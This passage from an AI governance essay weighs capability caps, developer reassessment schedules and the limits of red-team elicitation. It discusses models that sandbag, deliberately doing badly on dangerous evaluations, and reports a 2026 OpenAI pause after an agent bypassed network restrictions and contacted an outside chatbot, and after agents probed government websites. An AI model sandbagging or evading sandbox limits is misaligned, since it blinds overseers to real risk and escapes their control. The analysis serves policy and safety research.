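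A publicly available model with a cap on further training would therefore appear in at least two reports a year, a more regular schedule than under the old rule. But the policy does not explicitly require Anthropic to rerun its tests with newer harnesses each time. It asks for evaluation results and other relevant evidence, and old results might be enough. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, welcomes the greater transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

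### OpenAI's framework and the EU code

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model. It calls for testing with the best harnesses available at the time and a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI promises to follow improvements in publicly available techniques and reassess its models as needed, but sets no interval. A major change in how it offers an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, can also require a new assessment.

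The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is more specific. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security requires signatories to include a safety margin for capability gains after the assessment and for capabilities the tests missed. Their elicitation must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model and must reflect how customers are expected to use the model, including their harnesses and tools.

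Signatories must update their report to the EU's AI Office when they have good reason to think the old safety case no longer holds. More post-training, new tools or more inference compute could each be such a reason. A developer must normally send an update on its most capable models at least every six months. One exception applies when the model's capabilities have not changed. This exception could be hard to rely on for a model with fixed weights, because a developer can't know that nothing has changed unless it tests the model again in the latest harnesses.

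| Rules | Who reassesses the model | When |
|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2024 | Developer, with possible outside audit | Before a significant action, such as releasing weights |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of better elicitation |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic, sometimes with outside review | Every three to six months, plus some cases in between |
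| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI | After major changes in deployment, or when techniques improve |
| EU code, July 2025 | Developer that signed the code | Every six months for its most capable models, or after important changes |

All of these rules leave the main testing to the model's developer, even though others may make much of the improvement. Symbolica, for example, had no duty under Anthropic's policy to test Opus 4.6 for dangerous capabilities in Symbolica's harness. A developer has to notice such work and test it.

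### When elicitation can bound risk

Tests of this kind are supposed to give an upper limit on what a model might do after release, and Redwood Research examines when they can. A developer cannot test everything that users might do with a model, so it pays a red team to try to misuse it. If the red team is larger and more skilled than the attackers, its best result is probably at least as dangerous as theirs. For example, a hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse a model, and are probably more skilled.

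This argument works best for what Redwood Research calls a stationary deployment, in which the model and its surroundings stay the same. Fixed weights are not enough to make a deployment stationary, because harnesses and fine-tuning methods keep improving, and no red team can match the improvements that all the world's machine learning researchers will find over the next ten years.

Redwood Research proposes treating a changing deployment as a series of short, stable ones. The developer tests the model under current conditions and repeats the test as methods improve. The red team can read the same publications as the attackers, so it does not have to invent every new method itself. It has a reasonable chance of keeping up with lone attackers, but less chance against a well-funded group with secret methods.

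The solution depends on the weights staying on secure servers. If a new test shows that a better harness has made the model dangerous, the developer can restrict tools, block certain users or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can still discover the danger by testing its own copy, but it can't do anything about the copies other people have. The test before release would therefore have to cover every method anyone might develop later, including fine-tuning that removes the safeguards. Anthropic accepted in its 2025 policy that, for this reason, it might be difficult or impossible for a model with released weights to pass tests of its safeguards.

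The red team's result is also a poor upper limit if the model sandbags, deliberately doing badly on dangerous tasks to appear safe. Redwood Research argues that if a model sandbags on many tasks, ordinary training to make it more useful will probably remove the behaviour. It adds that if the model sandbags on only a few, its unusual pattern of results may reveal the sandbagging, provided testers have a good idea of how well it should do.

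Fine-tuning on the dangerous task may remove sandbagging, but only if the training includes tasks on which the model sandbags. Suppose testers have ten dangerous tasks and use five for fine-tuning and five for the final test. If the model sandbags only when asked to collude with another model, and the collusion task is in the test set, fine-tuning won't correct the sandbagging, and the low score will look like a lack of ability. With thousands of similar tasks, a random split would probably put some that trigger sandbagging in the training set, but testers rarely have that many.

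Developers can check their methods on models that researchers have trained to hide an ability, such as the password-locked models described earlier. Redwood Research points out that the researchers know how well those models can do because they have seen them do it, so the check can't reveal abilities that no known method brings out. A safety margin has to allow for exactly those abilities.

### What each kind of cap leaves open

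A regulator can also reduce the margin it needs by restricting the ways a model might improve, but each restriction leaves other routes open.

| Limit on | Gains still possible | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Better harnesses, longer runs, any post-training below the limit | Deciding which computation to count |
| Post-training | Better prompts and harnesses, longer runs | Useful training runs can be tiny |
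| Inference compute | Harnesses that use fewer tokens | Users can divide a task among accounts |
| Harness research | Longer runs and more attempts in existing harnesses | Harnesses are ordinary software |
| Release of weights | Everything the developer does itself, and harnesses built by its customers | Theft |

Limits on training compute are the easiest to enforce because few organisations can afford large training runs. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4's training compute cost about $50 million. Some of the enhancements in their survey needed less than 0.01% of the original training compute, which for GPT-4 would cost less than $5,000. Inspectors can look for large data centres, but they can't look for every project that small.

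*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, discusses a related weakness in existing rules, which often use training compute to identify the most capable models. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A model below the threshold may perform like one above it if its developer uses more computation for each answer.

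Ord distinguishes between using the extra computation to serve customers and using it in training. When it is used to serve customers, the best results stay expensive, so even someone who has stolen the weights needs a lot of chips to get those results. That gives regulators some protection, though falling prices gradually remove it. When it is used in training, a developer spends computation on long, careful answers and trains the model to produce similar ones with less. Progress could then be fast and hard to see from outside. A limit on post-training would block this second use but leave customers free to buy longer runs.

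A limit on inference compute would have to apply to each task, because a model's ability to solve a hard problem depends on how long it can work on that problem. A developer can count the tokens an account uses but can't easily tell whether ten accounts are working on the same problem. Such a limit also wouldn't prevent gains from harnesses that use tokens more efficiently, like the one that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score while cutting its token use.

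Harness research would be the hardest to restrict, because a harness can be a very short program. Banning harness improvements would mean banning much of the ordinary work of connecting AI to other software. The developer could instead ban just the most dangerous uses of its service, but it would first have to recognise them.

A ban on releasing weights mainly preserves the option of responding later. It also keeps fine-tuning under the developer's control, unless someone steals the model. This makes it a useful addition to almost any other cap. However, it does not limit what the developer or its customers can achieve, and it prevents outside researchers from studying and modifying the model freely.

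### A broad treaty and a broad pause

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, combines several of these limits. Scher, who made the case for a large overhang, co-wrote it. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and post-training runs above 10²³. It would also require countries to keep large groups of AI chips in monitored facilities and restrict research into methods that make AI more capable or more efficient. People could keep using existing models.

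The separate limit on post-training closes a gap that a ban on pretraining alone would leave, but it still permits large runs. The limit of 10²³ operations is about a third of the computation used to train GPT-3, by the figures that Davidson and colleagues use. It is also about 4,000 times the fine-tuning run in *s1*, which took seven chip-hours and at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. To prevent gains from runs that small, the treaty depends on its restrictions on research, which are much harder to verify than the location of chips.

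OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was broader in that it also restricted the company's use of models it had already trained. In a report published by 25 September, OpenAI announced that it would stop other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Press Trust of India traces the decision to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The Associated Press instead links it to incidents in the summer, when OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

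Removing tools blocks most of the gains that depend on harnesses without having to judge each harness separately, and the model can still answer questions. OpenAI's pause shows that a developer is willing to announce such a limit for its own systems. It is weak evidence that a developer would accept a long cap, because OpenAI was responding to a loss of control over its agents rather than to better elicitation, and it could end the pause whenever it chose.

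Pausing evaluation as well as training stops the tests that would show whether better methods of using a model have made it more dangerous. A long cap would therefore need an exception for testers, with strong security around their work.

### The case for narrow caps

Wide caps would also interfere with the research that a pause is meant to make time for. Alignment researchers fine-tune models, build harnesses to monitor them and run large numbers of experiments. If AI systems end up doing most of that research, as Carlsmith expects they might, a strict limit on inference compute would greatly reduce how much gets done. Ordinary users would also lose some of the useful work that AI does for them, and the more they lost, the more reason they would have to evade the rules or press for their repeal.

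International competition adds to the problem. Anthropic explains in its current policy that it can't commit alone to following its recommendations for the whole industry, because developers with weaker protections might then set the pace. A government would face a similar problem if it restricted harnesses at home but couldn't check whether other countries did too.

A narrow cap would control large training runs and the release of weights, which inspectors might be able to check, and leave most harness work alone. It would have to take effect at a lower level of capability to allow for the gains it does not prevent. In the worked example, regulators who expect 8 points of later gains can set the cap at a score of 52%. To allow for a gain of 16 points, they have to set it at 44%. They give up some useful capability at the start but avoid having to police everyone's software.

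A narrow cap is risky because its allowance may be wrong. A new method as effective as chain-of-thought prompting was in 2022 could use up the whole margin within months. Regulators would therefore need to retest the model regularly in the best public harnesses, and agree in advance what to do if it gets too close to the threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy lists responses such as blocking certain answers, switching to a less capable model in the affected field, replacing the model altogether or, as a last resort, deleting the weights. Each of these is still possible ten years into a cap, as long as nobody else has a copy of the weights.
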